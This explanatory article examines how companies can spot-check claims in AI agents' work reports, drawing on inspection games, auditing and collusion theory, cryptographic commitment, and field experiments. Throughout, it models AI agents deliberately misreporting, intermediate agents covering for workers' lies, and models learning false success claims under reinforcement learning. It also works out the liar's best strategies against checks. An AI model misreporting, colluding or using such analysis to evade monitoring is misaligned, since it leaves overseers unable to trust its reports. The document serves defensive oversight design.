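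Some AI checkers give each action a score instead of a verdict, which helps people decide where to look first. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) used a second model's internal probabilities to estimate whether an agent's action was correct. On difficult programming tasks, this method scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a wrong one 82.5% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the agent's own stated confidence. That result needed a large model. On a broader set of tasks, a smaller model had only a slight advantage, and the method failed on tasks where most errors were omissions.

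In the release example, software could first compare the 1,000 claims with the records wherever a rule can decide whether a claim is true. An AI checker could then examine all the claims with their evidence, and a person could check the ones it flags. If the AI performed as well as Claude Haiku 5.5 did on chip designs, checking its 27 flags would take 270 of the person's 500 minutes. The remaining 230 minutes would allow 23 random deep checks of unflagged claims, to catch errors that both the software and the AI miss. If 10% of those claims contained such errors, 23 perfect checks would have a 91% chance of finding at least one, but the chance would fall to 37% if only 2% did.

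## Detecting deliberate misreporting

An agent that deliberately misreports can make one false claim where it matters most and tell the truth everywhere else. Checking a random $n$ of the $N$ claims catches that lie with probability $n/N$, however important it is. In the release example, checking 50 of the 1,000 claims gives a 5% chance of catching the lie, whether it is about leaked card numbers or a misspelt menu.

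Arms inspectors, auditors and organisers of distributed computing projects have long had to assume that somebody might deliberately misreport, and their theories show how well a sampling plan works against someone who knows the plan. These worst-case results hold whatever an agent's motives are.

### Inspection games

A statistical test normally treats the data as a product of chance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends such tests to data that the inspected party can manipulate to hide a violation. The test then becomes a game between an inspector with limited resources and an *inspectee* who gains from an undetected violation, and each chooses with the other's options in mind.

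Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed an early version in which the inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes the rules. There are more periods than inspections, and the inspectee sees each inspection and commits at most one violation. When a detected violation costs the inspectee as much as an undetected one gains, the inspector's best probability of inspecting now, with $T$ periods and $m$ inspections left, is

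$$p=\frac{S(T-1,\,m-1)}{S(T,\,m)},\qquad S(T,m)=\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{T}{i}.$$

An inspector with one inspection to use over three periods should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still unused, the inspector should use it in the second period with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the third. If a successful violation is worth 1 to the inspectee, this plan limits the inspectee's expected gain to 1/2.

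Giving each period an equal chance of inspection works less well, because the inspectee can wait until the inspection is over and then violate safely. This succeeds whenever the inspection falls in the first or second period, so the inspectee's expected gain is 2/3. If the inspectee couldn't see the inspections, equal chances would be the best plan and would reduce the gain to 1/3. A company that audits several batches of reports should therefore not reveal which batches it has checked until the last batch is complete.

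Von Stengel also shows that the inspector's best schedule stays the same however many violations the inspectee intends and whatever each one is worth. This helps because an inspector usually can't tell what happened in a period without an inspection. But in that game, the reward for a violation depends on how many have already succeeded, not on the period in which it happens. In a report, some claims are worth more to a liar than others, and the checks have to account for that.

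### Weighting checks by what a lie is worth

Consider a report with three claims. A successful lie about the first is worth 10 to the liar, about the second 5, and about the third 1. The checker has time for one check, and a lie that the checker catches is worth nothing. If the checker examines claim $i$ with probability $p_i$, a lie about it brings an expected gain of $v_i(1-p_i)$, where $v_i$ is its value. The liar picks the claim with the highest expected gain:

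| Chance of checking each claim | Gain from lying about the first | About the second | About the third | Liar's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| In proportion to value | 3.75 | 3.44 | 0.94 | 3.75 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1 | 3.33 |

No plan can do better than the last one. Bringing the liar's gain below 3.33 would require checking the first claim more than two-thirds of the time and the second more than one-third, which adds up to more than one check. The third claim needs no check because even an undetected lie about it gains only 1.

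The same reasoning works for any number of claims. With $n$ checks, the best probabilities are

$$p_i=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{g}{v_i}\right),\qquad \sum_i p_i=n,$$

where $g$ is the gain that the liar can still expect. The checker lowers $g$ until the checks run out.

The liar's best plan against this checker is to lie about the first claim one time in three and about the second two times in three, because the first is better protected. The checker then catches equal numbers of lies about the two claims, although one is worth twice as much. Records of past detections are therefore a poor guide to which claims are most valuable to a liar. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an analysis of arms control in which inspectors also have to put more effort into groups of items where violators have more to gain, and violations concentrate in those groups too.

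The figure of 3.33 assumes that the checker recognises every lie it examines and that the liar tells only one. If the checker recognises only 80% of the lies it examines, the best probabilities of checking the three claims become 3/4, 1/4 and 0, and the liar's gain rises to 4. The gain can also reach 4 if the liar lies about both the second and third claims. Even if one detected lie wipes out the liar's whole gain, this brings $(5+1)\times 2/3 = 4$, because the checker never looks at the third claim.

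The most important assumption is that the checker knows how much each claim is worth to the liar. If the third claim is really worth 10, a plan that never checks it leaves the liar a gain of 10, compared with 6.67 under uniform checking. Spreading a fifth of the checks uniformly would reduce that gain only to 9.33. Since the company may not know a claim's value to the liar, a reasonable substitute is to ask which decision would change if the claim were false, and what that change would cost.

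When the stakes are clear, weighting checks toward the most important claims can greatly reduce what a liar expects to gain. Suppose a lie is worth 100 on each of the 30 claims that could block the release and 1 on each of the other 970. Fifty checks drawn uniformly at random leave an expected gain of up to 95 from a single lie, while verifying all 30 and sampling 20 of the others leaves at most 0.98. If the company has time for only ten checks, it should draw all ten at random from the 30, which leaves a gain of up to 67, compared with 99 for ten uniform checks.

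### Fixing the reports before the draw

All these probabilities assume the report is complete before the checker selects anything. Otherwise, a worker that had skipped its tests could run only the ones the checker asked about. Dresher warned in 1962 that someone might tamper with the population an inspector samples from.

*Uncheatable grid computing* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2004) considers this problem for calculations that a supervisor divides among other people's computers. Each participant has to apply a function to every input on a list but returns only the results of interest. If a participant processes half the list and reports that the rest contained nothing interesting, the supervisor sees no sign of the missing work.

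In *commitment-based sampling*, the participant first computes every result and sends the supervisor the root of a Merkle tree built from them. The supervisor chooses inputs at random only after receiving the root. For each selected input, the participant must provide the result and an inclusion proof that it was in the original tree, and the supervisor repeats the calculation. For a list of ten billion results, each inclusion proof contains 34 hashes, so the proofs for a sample of 1,000 take up about a megabyte.

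A participant that computed a share $c$ of the results, and can guess each of the others correctly with probability $u$, passes $m$ checks with probability

$$\bigl(c+(1-c)u\bigr)^m.$$

A worker that did only half its task and can't guess the rest has a $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, chance of passing three checks. TIG's *Probabilistic Verification*, the documentation for a distributed computing protocol, gives the same example as a detection rate of 87.5%. If each result is only "yes" or "no" and a guess is right half the time, a 95% chance of detecting the same worker takes 11 checks instead of five. Detailed results are harder to guess, which is another reason to ask workers for them.

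Commitment does little against a small amount of cheating. If the participant skipped only one of the $N$ results, the chance of detection is back to $m/N$. The stronger schemes in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Mironov, 2001) let participants prove that they did most of the work, which is enough for many calculations but not for a release with one dangerous fault.

In the release example, the company should freeze the worker, intermediate and final reports and the traces before it draws a sample, and give their hashes to an outside witness. It should also freeze the list of claims by then. Workers can still correct honest mistakes afterwards, but each correction should be a new, dated entry. If the checker had already selected the claim before it was corrected, the checker should count the original version.

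### Keeping the draw unpredictable

The company can disclose how likely it is to check each type of claim. The liar's gain of 3.33 in the three-claim game already allows for a liar who knows these probabilities. Until the reports are final, the company must keep secret which claims the draw will select.

Inspections that look random may be predictable in practice. Avenhaus discusses a 1997 complaint by Munich's treasurer that fines from ticket inspections covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. One explanation was that people who regularly travelled without a ticket often recognised the inspectors before the check began. A checker of agents' reports is also predictable if it always examines the first claim in each report or never examines long traces.

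A computer's random numbers can also be predictable. Ordinary software generates them from a starting number, the *seed*, and anyone who has the seed and the program can work out the sample. Crynux's *Verifiable Secret Sampling*, the documentation for a network that runs computing tasks, describes a way to avoid this. A blockchain generates the seed only after an application submits a task, so the application can't choose it. The application then combines the seed with its private key in a *verifiable random function*, which gives an output that nobody else can predict but that others can verify later. The task goes to validation if the output ends in 0, which happens about one time in ten. The computers that run the tasks can't tell which ones are selected.

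A company can draw a verifiable random sample without a blockchain. It can announce the sampling program in advance, wait for the witness to receive the hashes, and then take the seed from a source that neither the agents nor the checker controls, such as dice rolled in front of several people. If it publishes the seed after the audit, anyone can confirm that the checker examined the selected claims and didn't replace inconvenient ones.

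### Spot-checks on volunteer computers

Volunteer computing projects, such as SETI@home's search of radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, give parts of a large calculation to strangers. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* examines how such a project can cope with volunteers who submit wrong results on purpose. The organiser checks each result with probability $q$. If a check finds even one wrong result, the organiser discards and redoes all of that volunteer's work and, if possible, bans the volunteer from the project.

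If a saboteur falsifies a share $x$ of its $t$ results, the organiser catches it with probability

$$1-(1-qx)^t.$$

The saboteur does little harm if it falsifies very few results, and soon gets caught if it falsifies many. The expected share of wrong results that survive is $x(1-qx)^t$, which is greatest when $x$ is about $1/(qt)$. At that rate, the saboteur escapes about 37% of the time. If saboteurs make up a share $z$ of all volunteers, Sarmenta's bound on the share of accepted results that are wrong is approximately

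$$\frac{1}{qte}\cdot\frac{z}{1-z},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. With 5% saboteurs, 50 results per volunteer and a check on one result in ten, at most about 0.4% of the accepted results are wrong on average. Without checks, the figure could be 5%. The checks make the calculation take about 11% longer.

The alternative is voting, which gives each task to several volunteers and accepts matching answers. This at least doubles the work. When two answers must match and 5% of volunteers are saboteurs, Sarmenta's approximation gives an error rate between 0.7% and 4%. However, each additional matching answer required cuts the error rate by a large factor, while spot-checks reduce it only in proportion to the amount of work each volunteer does. The two methods therefore work best together. Sarmenta simulated a system that gives more credence to volunteers who have passed more spot-checks and repeats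 each task until the answer is credible enough. With 20% saboteurs, it needed about three times the original work to reach an error rate of one in a million, while voting alone would have needed more than 32 times.

These bounds limit the average share of wrong results, which may not be enough. An error rate of 0.4% still means 40 wrong results in 10,000. Sarmenta notes that a few wrong pixels do no harm in a computer-generated image, but that some other calculations can't tolerate a single error.

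Banning also works only if a saboteur can't return under another name. If it leaves after $l$ results and rejoins, the bound becomes $z/(ql)$. If it leaves after ten results and one result in ten is checked, the bound is $z$, so the spot-checks guarantee no improvement. The leaf workers in the release example file only five claims each before a new worker takes over, so dismissing one worker accomplishes little. The company should instead pool the results of similar workers, as it would when looking for fabricated reports, and decide whether to keep using their shared model and instructions.

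### Making one lie require many

A single lie is hard to catch because the rest of the report can remain true. The company can make it easier to catch by asking for records that depend on one another. A worker that falsely claims all 48 payment tests passed might then also have to falsify the result of a particular test, the branch total, the list of open faults and the running times. Software can find the contradiction without sampling if the worker changes only the headline claim, while a random check is more likely to find a false statement if the worker changes every record.

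Checking 50 random records out of 1,000 has a 5% chance of catching a lie that requires one false record, about a 65% chance if the lie requires 20, and about a 96% chance if it requires 60. These rates apply only if the checker can compare each record with independent evidence. If a worker copied 20 entries from its own false total, the entries will agree with one another, so comparing them only with each other won't reveal the lie. It's better if different tools write the records.

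*Error-correcting codes* apply the same principle mathematically. Engineers designed them to let a receiver repair a message after noise had changed part of it. The sender adds redundant symbols so that any two different messages become very different once encoded.

For example, suppose a module has 47 passed tests and one failed test. The worker encodes these figures as the line $y=47+x$ and writes down its height at the ten points from $x=0$ to $x=9$. A false report of 48 passes and no failures would give the line $y=48$. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and these meet at $x=1$, so the two lists differ in nine of their ten places. Someone with an independent copy of the true figures could check one random place in the worker's list and detect the lie 90% of the time.

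Longer lists of numbers require curves instead of lines. A *Reed–Solomon code* treats 100 numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at, say, 1,000 points, using a form of arithmetic with a finite set of numbers. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than 99 points, so changing even one of the 100 numbers changes at least 901 of the 1,000 encoded values. Comparing one encoded value at random detects the change at least 90.1% of the time, while comparing one of the original numbers at random would detect a single changed number 1% of the time.

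The code makes it easy to notice when two sets of figures differ, but it can't produce the true figures. If only the worker knows how many tests failed, it can encode a false count and the report will be just as consistent as if the count were true.

### Proofs that need only a few random checks

Computer scientists have extended this idea from lists of figures to entire proofs. Suppose someone claims that a map with 1,000 borders can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. The obvious proof is a coloured map. If the claim is false, the map might have only one border between matching countries, and a checker who examines one border at random would find it one time in 1,000.

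A *probabilistically checkable proof* removes this advantage. The prover has to restate the map problem as a larger puzzle with many small rules, each involving only a few entries. If a valid colouring exists, some solution to the new puzzle satisfies every rule; otherwise, every attempted solution breaks at least a fixed share of them. If that share were 1%, a checker would have a 95% chance of finding a broken rule by testing 299 at random, whether the puzzle had ten thousand rules or a billion.

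The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, in its usual form shows that any claim with a conventional proof that a computer can check efficiently also has a proof that can be checked by reading a constant number of bits. The checker always accepts a correct proof of a true claim and rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time. Ten independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in 1,000. The prover must fix the proof before the checker chooses where to look, for example by sending a Merkle root.

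The sentences in an ordinary report are mostly independent, so a worker can claim that a backup restored correctly when it didn't, without changing anything else in the report. A mathematical proof can't settle matters of judgment or whether the worker looked at the right server.

For some leaf work, a worker could in principle supply a proof that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. Compiling a fixed version of the software is one example, because it is a deterministic calculation. Producing such a proof generally takes far more computing than the task itself, and the proof doesn't show whether the input was the right one. For most claims in the release report, a company can use only the general approach of making records depend on one another.

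### Collusion between layers

An intermediate agent that checks its workers' reports is useful only if it passes on what it finds. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) was the first paper to analyse bribery in a three-level organisation. In its model, a principal hires a supervisor to find out what an agent is doing, and the agent can pay the supervisor to conceal the evidence. To get an honest report, the principal has to make honesty worth at least as much to the supervisor as the bribe.

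*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who want to know whether a manager is telling the truth. They have an internal auditor, who costs them nothing but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who is expensive but never colludes. The best contract may be one in which the shareholders send in the external auditor at random, so that they don't have to pay for a full external audit every time. Harsher punishment can't simply replace external audits, because a manager with more to lose can offer the internal auditor a larger bribe. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be completely useless, even when the penalties for fraud are very stiff.

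These models concern people who respond to money, but AI agents would not need a bribe to produce the same pattern of reports. An intermediate agent might let a false claim through because rejecting the report would make its own branch look unfinished, or because it runs on the same model as the worker and judges the claim the same way.

Random external checks help most when an intermediate agent goes along with its workers' lies. Suppose each intermediate agent examines all 100 claims from its workers and catches 80% of the false ones, and a separate checker who never makes a mistake deep-checks a random 10% of the claims. In an honest branch, the two together catch a given false claim 82% of the time. In a branch where the intermediate agent goes along with the lie, the rate is 10%. Improving the intermediate agent's accuracy to 95% would raise the rate in the honest branch to 95.5% but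 leave the rate in the dishonest branch at 10%. Doubling the external checks would raise the dishonest branch's rate to 20%.

If the external checks draw on the workers' full list of claims, they also show how well the intermediate agent catches false ones. An honest agent that catches 80% of false claims would miss four independent ones in a row only about once in 600 times. If the external checker finds four false claims in a branch that the intermediate agent passed, the company has good reason to recheck the whole branch, although a shared blind spot could produce the same result.

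The possibility of forged evidence can also change how often a principal should audit. *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2004) finds that more frequent audits bring the principal no benefit if a colluding auditor can only conceal evidence, but become valuable if the auditor can also forge it. This result depends on the contracts in Kessler's model, so a company can't use it to set an audit frequency.

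The assumption that an external auditor never colludes may not hold for AI checkers. A checker that runs on the same model as the workers, and can read their messages or has an interest in finishing the same release, isn't really external. A person or a different model outside the branch comes closer to Kofman and Lawarree's external auditor, as long as the agents being checked can't influence who is assigned to check them.

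### Repeated rounds

If an agent tells one lie in every round and each audit catches it with probability $p$, the chance of at least one detection in $T$ rounds is

$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

At 5% per round, the chance of detection reaches 51% after 14 rounds and 95% after 59. On average, the agent tells 19 undetected lies before the first detection. The formula holds only if each round uses a fresh, independent draw and the agent lies every time. If it lies in only one round out of ten, at random, the chance of detection over 59 rounds falls to about 26%.

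The protection from spot checks depends on how many lies the agent needs. If the chance of catching a lie is 5% per round, a plan that takes 14 lies has a 49% chance of going undetected, and one that takes 45 has a 10% chance. One of von Stengel's examples is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the greatest reward comes with the theft that completes a bomb. Inspectors have many chances to interrupt such a plan. A plan that needs only one lie succeeds 95% of the time, and checks in later rounds come too late to prevent it.

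Later audits can still uncover an old lie. If the company keeps the traces and checks a new random 5% of an old release's claims each month, it has a 46% chance of finding a particular false claim within a year. This helps when the harm grows over time, as with a billing error that affects a few more customers each day. Avenhaus analyses this kind of inspection, where the inspector's loss grows the longer detection takes, and interim visits are meant to shorten that time. Before an irreversible step, such as deleting the only copy of a customer database, the company has to verify the claims that the step depends on.

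## Whether the prospect of a check makes reports more accurate

Spot checks can improve reports by *detection*, when a checker finds a false claim and someone corrects it, or by *deterrence*, when the prospect of a check leads a worker to report accurately. Audit results alone don't show how much the checks deter false reports. If 200 checks find no false claims, the prospect of a check may have kept the workers accurate, or they may have been accurate anyway. Measuring deterrence requires comparing similar reporters who face different chances of a check. Large field experiments in India and Indonesia did this with people.

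### When misreporting doesn't pay

Suppose a false claim brings a worker a gain $G$ if nobody discovers it. If a checker does discover it, the worker forfeits the gain and loses a further $L$. The checker examines each claim with probability $p$ and recognises a false one with probability $s$, the sensitivity, so the chance of discovery is $ps$. On average, the false claim brings the worker

$$(1-ps)G-psL.$$

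This is zero or less, so that misreporting doesn't pay, when

$$ps\ge\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

For example, a leaf worker that skips its payment tests and reports that they passed might gain 1 point if the false claim goes undiscovered and lose 9 if it is discovered. The chance of discovery must then be at least 1 in 10 for the worker to expect no gain from the false report. In the release example, a perfect checker would have to examine 100 of the 1,000 claims, and one that detects 80% of the false claims it examines would have to examine 125. If the second checker has time for only 50 claims, it has a 4% chance of discovering a given false claim, so the loss would have to be at least 24 points.

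The table gives the share of claims that the checker has to examine:

| Further loss after discovery | Perfect checker | Sensitivity of 80% | Sensitivity of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | impossible | impossible |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 62.5% | impossible |
| 4 times the gain | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 99 times the gain | 1% | 1.25% | 2.5% |

The first row applies to companies whose only response to a false report is to send it back for correction. A worker caught misreporting is then no worse off than if it had reported honestly, so with a sample of any size, misreporting still leaves it better off on average.

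A check rate that deters one lie also deters several, provided that a single discovery forfeits all the gains. In the 9-point example, if each lie has a 10% chance of discovery, one lie breaks even and two lose 0.09 points on average. But deterring a lie worth 10 points, with the same further loss of 9, would require a 53% chance of discovery, so valuable claims need more checks, as in inspection games.

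False flags weaken deterrence because honest workers sometimes lose points too. If the checker with 80% sensitivity wrongly flags 3% of true claims and the worker loses 9 points for each flag, the required check rate rises from 12.5% to 12.9%. If it wrongly flags 30%, the required rate rises to 18.9%. The company can avoid most of this effect by having a person confirm each flag before imposing a penalty.

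### Paying for agreement with a trusted check

Often a worker gains nothing from misreporting except saved effort. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) study this case in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, using students who grade one another's essays as their main example. In their *spot-checking mechanism*, a trusted evaluator also grades the essay with probability $p$, and separate rules set the rewards for checked and unchecked reports. In the simplest version, a checked report earns more if it agrees with the trusted grade, and an unchecked report earns a fixed amount whatever it contains.

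Let $c$ be the cost of careful work. When a check takes place, a careful report earns $E_h$ on average, and the best report that takes no effort earns $E_l$. The fixed reward for unchecked reports is the same in both cases, so careful work pays when

$$p\ge\frac{c}{E_h-E_l}.$$

Suppose workers have to say whether software modules are safe, and half of the modules are. A checked report earns 1 point if it matches the trusted verdict. A careful worker matches it 90% of the time and a guess matches it 50% of the time, so careful work adds an average of 0.4 points to a checked report. If careful work takes effort equivalent to losing 0.1 points, the company has to check more than 0.1/0.4, or 25%, of reports to make careful work the better choice. It is then better whatever the other workers do, which game theorists call a *dominant strategy*.

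Gao and colleagues show that adding *peer prediction* to spot checks can increase the number of checks the company needs. Peer prediction rewards reporters according to how their answers compare with those of their peers, which is information that the fixed reward for unchecked reports seems to waste. In the simplest form, two workers each earn a point if their reports match. If everyone else works carefully, careful work is a good way to match them.

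Workers can agree without doing the work. Students can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance, and agents could copy a status label from the top of a file. In the model, this kind of signal takes no effort to observe, is the same for everyone and is unrelated to the item's true quality. Workers who all report it always match one another, while a worker who reads the file spends effort and matches the others less often.

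In the example, suppose unchecked reports now earn a point for matching another worker. Two careful workers whose errors are independent match 82% of the time, while workers who copy the label always match each other. The average results are:

$$\text{all careful: }0.9p+0.82(1-p)-0.1,\qquad \text{all copying: }0.5p+(1-p).$$

The company would have to check at least 48% of reports for the workers to be better off when all of them are careful. That is nearly twice the 25% that the simple scheme requires. Even at 48%, a single worker among copiers does better by copying, and the company would have to check 67% to make being careful the better choice for that worker.

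The general proof has the same structure. The company must check often enough either to make a lone worker abandon the shared shortcut or to make the honest outcome better for everyone. Both take at least as many checks as motivating one worker whose reward doesn't depend on the others. The result requires that, without checks and if the work took no effort, workers could settle on the shortcut and all earn more by doing so. According to Gao and colleagues, every peer-prediction scheme they knew of that works without advance knowledge of how reports are related meets this requirement under natural conditions.

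Several assumptions limit the result. Gao and colleagues fix the size of the rewards and treat them as free to the organiser, like grades or points, so they compare the schemes only by the number of checks. They also assume that careful work is worthwhile for someone who knows a check is coming, and that the trusted evaluators are unbiased, though they may make mistakes. The comparison favours peer prediction in one respect, because peer prediction only has to make the honest outcome the best one for the group, while the simple scheme makes honesty the best choice for each worker.

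Evidence on how people respond to peer prediction is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. The same researchers reported in an earlier study that the simple scheme worked well over three years in a large university class.

They also describe a design by de Alfaro and colleagues that resembles a hierarchy of agents. Trusted graders check the students at the top of a tree, and peer prediction motivates the students in each layer below. Honest reporting is then the only stable outcome if the top layer's incentive is strong enough. The students must know which layer they are in, and the incentive in the lower layers depends on the students above reporting honestly.

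### How much comparison with peers can replace checks

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the general conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They rate a scheme by its *spot check equivalence*, the share of tasks that an ideal spot-checker would have to verify to motivate people equally well. A score of 0.5 means the scheme motivates people as well as checking half the tasks against the truth.

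One simulation had 50 people working on 500 tasks, with five people on each task. When the goal was to get people to work at 60% of full effort, rewarding matching answers was more effective than checking 60% of the tasks. Peer prediction was much less useful when the target effort was low, because careless peers provide a noisy standard of comparison.

Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to three differences. They reward people by rank in a tournament, whereas Gao and colleagues add up a reward for each task. They also let payments vary in size. If accuracy and the cost of effort stay fixed, doubling the reward for a correct checked report would halve the required check rate, so the 25% in the example depends on a reward of 1 point. Third, people in the simulation who make no effort give independent random answers, whereas those in the earlier model all give the same answer.

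The third difference matters most for AI agents. Sibling workers often share a model and make correlated errors, so their shortcuts will probably coincide more often than random answers would, but not always. Xu and colleagues accept that easy-to-get shared signals could be a strong objection to peer prediction. Their example is people who rate a language model's answers by how authoritative they sound, which is easier than checking whether they are true. A company that rewarded agents for agreement during training would risk teaching them to find the easiest answer to agree on. It is safer to use disagreement between siblings to decide where to check, and to base rewards on the checks.

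### Changing the check rate according to the report

A company can also make fewer checks by varying the check rate with what the worker reports. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) analyses a version in which a student earns a reward only if a trusted grader checks the report and agrees with it, so a check is a chance to earn something rather than a threat.

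In one example, 80% of assignments are good, and students and trusted graders each see the true quality 90% of the time. A lazy student who calls everything good agrees with the trusted grader 74% of the time, while a careful student agrees 82% of the time. If the reward for agreeing is worth 25 times the effort of careful grading, a fixed check rate would have to be 50% for that 8-point difference to justify the effort.

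Their formula instead gives a check rate of about 10% for reports of "good" and 29% for reports of "bad". Calling everything good earns much less at these rates, because reports of "good" are rarely checked. With three students per assignment, the trusted grader has to assess 18% of assignments instead of 50%. With ten students, the figure rises to 23%. The reduction disappears if both grades are equally common.

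The proof covers only two possible grades, and the organiser has to know how common each grade is and how accurate the graders are. In a software release, the scheme would reward workers more often for reporting a rare failure that a check confirms. But a company using it would rarely check claims that tests passed, which are the claims it most needs to check to catch false reports. It would still need to check a separate random sample of those claims.

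### Back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high readings may lose the client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 473 plants to either the new rules (233) or the existing ones (240).

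Under the new rules, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew how likely a check was but not which plants the engineers would visit. In the second year, the researchers also linked the fee to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

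To compare the two systems, the researchers sent the same engineers to some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. Auditors there had falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit in 29% of cases, often with readings just below it. The new rules cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In response, plants under the new rules reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

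This is strong evidence that the package worked, but it doesn't show how much the back-checks contributed. Under the new rules, plants also couldn't dismiss a strict auditor, and the fee was high enough to pay for real measurements, which the old average price of 24,000 rupees probably didn't cover. Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes together and explain that some probably wouldn't have worked alone. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients even if someone checked the readings.

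Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. This evidence is weaker because it compares two years, not two randomly chosen groups. The bonus also can't be the only reason for more accurate reports, because an auditor who faked every measurement saved about 26,000 rupees per audit, by the researchers' estimate, but could lose at most 17,500 in bonus. Fear of losing the right to work as an auditor may also have discouraged faking.

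In January 2015, the state regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking, according to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of audits on theft from road projects in 608 Indonesian villages. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. In subdistricts that Olken chose at random, villages were told that their projects were certain to be audited. They learned this after receiving the money but before construction began. Auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

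Olken measured theft independently of these audits. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers about their wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. Across all the villages, an average of about 24% of the spending was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points.

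Almost 20% was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited. Olken suggests that the quality of the auditors' evidence may help explain this. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedures and would not have proved theft, and prosecutions were rare. In the deterrence condition, $p$ was close to 1, but $s$ and $L$ were probably low. If an audit had a 20% chance of exposing a theft, for example, the penalty would have to be four times the amount stolen to deter it.

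The audits may also have shifted corruption into another form, since project officials gave more jobs to their relatives in audited villages. An agent under pressure to report test results correctly might similarly turn to selective omissions, which are harder to check.

Olken also tried to increase monitoring by the villagers. Invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some villages also received anonymous comment forms. Neither change had a measurable effect on missing money overall. The forms did reduce it when schools distributed them, because village leaders then couldn't steer the forms to their supporters. A channel for workers' complaints is likely to help little if it runs through the intermediate agent they are complaining about.

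The Gujarat reforms checked fewer reports but reduced misreporting by a much larger proportion. The engineers there repeated the auditor's measurement, and from the second year their results determined the auditor's pay. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that this caused the larger reduction, but their results fit the formula, in which a high check rate can't make up for checks that seldom expose anything or have few consequences.

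### What a penalty means for an AI agent

An AI agent has no salary to lose, so the company has to decide what $G$ and $L$ stand for. The clearest case is *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a model tries tasks, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high ones. Here $G$ is the extra reward that a false claim of success earns from a grader who believes it, and $L$ is the penalty the trainer imposes after a check. If the expected reward from misreporting is positive, training tends to strengthen misreporting, even if the model has no information about the check rate and no aversion to being caught.

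The trainer can set $L$ at any level, which is seldom possible with people, but frequent checks with moderate penalties are probably a better choice than very few checks with a very large penalty. The latter would satisfy the condition in theory. But if the chance of discovery is 1% and a training run contains 200 false reports, only two of them would be penalized on average, and there is a 13% chance that none would. The model may learn little from penalties this rare. Severe penalties also make false flags more damaging, because they may teach the model to make vague claims that nobody can mark as false.

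Removal from the task is a weaker deterrent, because a leaf worker that stops after five claims has no later work to lose.

A company can also tell its workers that it will check some claims. This might change their reports even without a penalty, since Guo and colleagues roughly halved the rate of unreported failures by telling models not to guess and to report any problem. The company could easily test the effect by telling one random group of workers that it checks half of all coverage statements, telling another group nothing about checks, and deep-checking equal numbers from both. If the announcement cut false coverage statements from 36% to 18%, about 95 workers in each group would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

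### Training models to confess

A trainer can also reward a model for admitting what it did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early proof of concept for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), the research paper on the method, suggests that poorly designed rewards in reinforcement learning cause some dishonesty by unintentionally encouraging models to misrepresent their actions.

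*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes training GPT-5-Thinking to write a *confession* on request after giving its answer. The confession assesses whether the answer complied with the model's instructions and policies, and its reward is separate from the reward for the answer. The paper reports that this training can lead a model to reveal deceptive behaviour that its main answers conceal.

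The deterrence condition helps explain why the rewards are separate. If admitting to a skipped test lowered the reward for the answer, the model would gain by hiding it. When admitting it doesn't affect that reward, $G$ is close to zero, and even occasional checks of the confession can make honesty the better choice. But because the confession doesn't reduce the reward for the shortcut either, the method can make reports more accurate without discouraging the shortcut.

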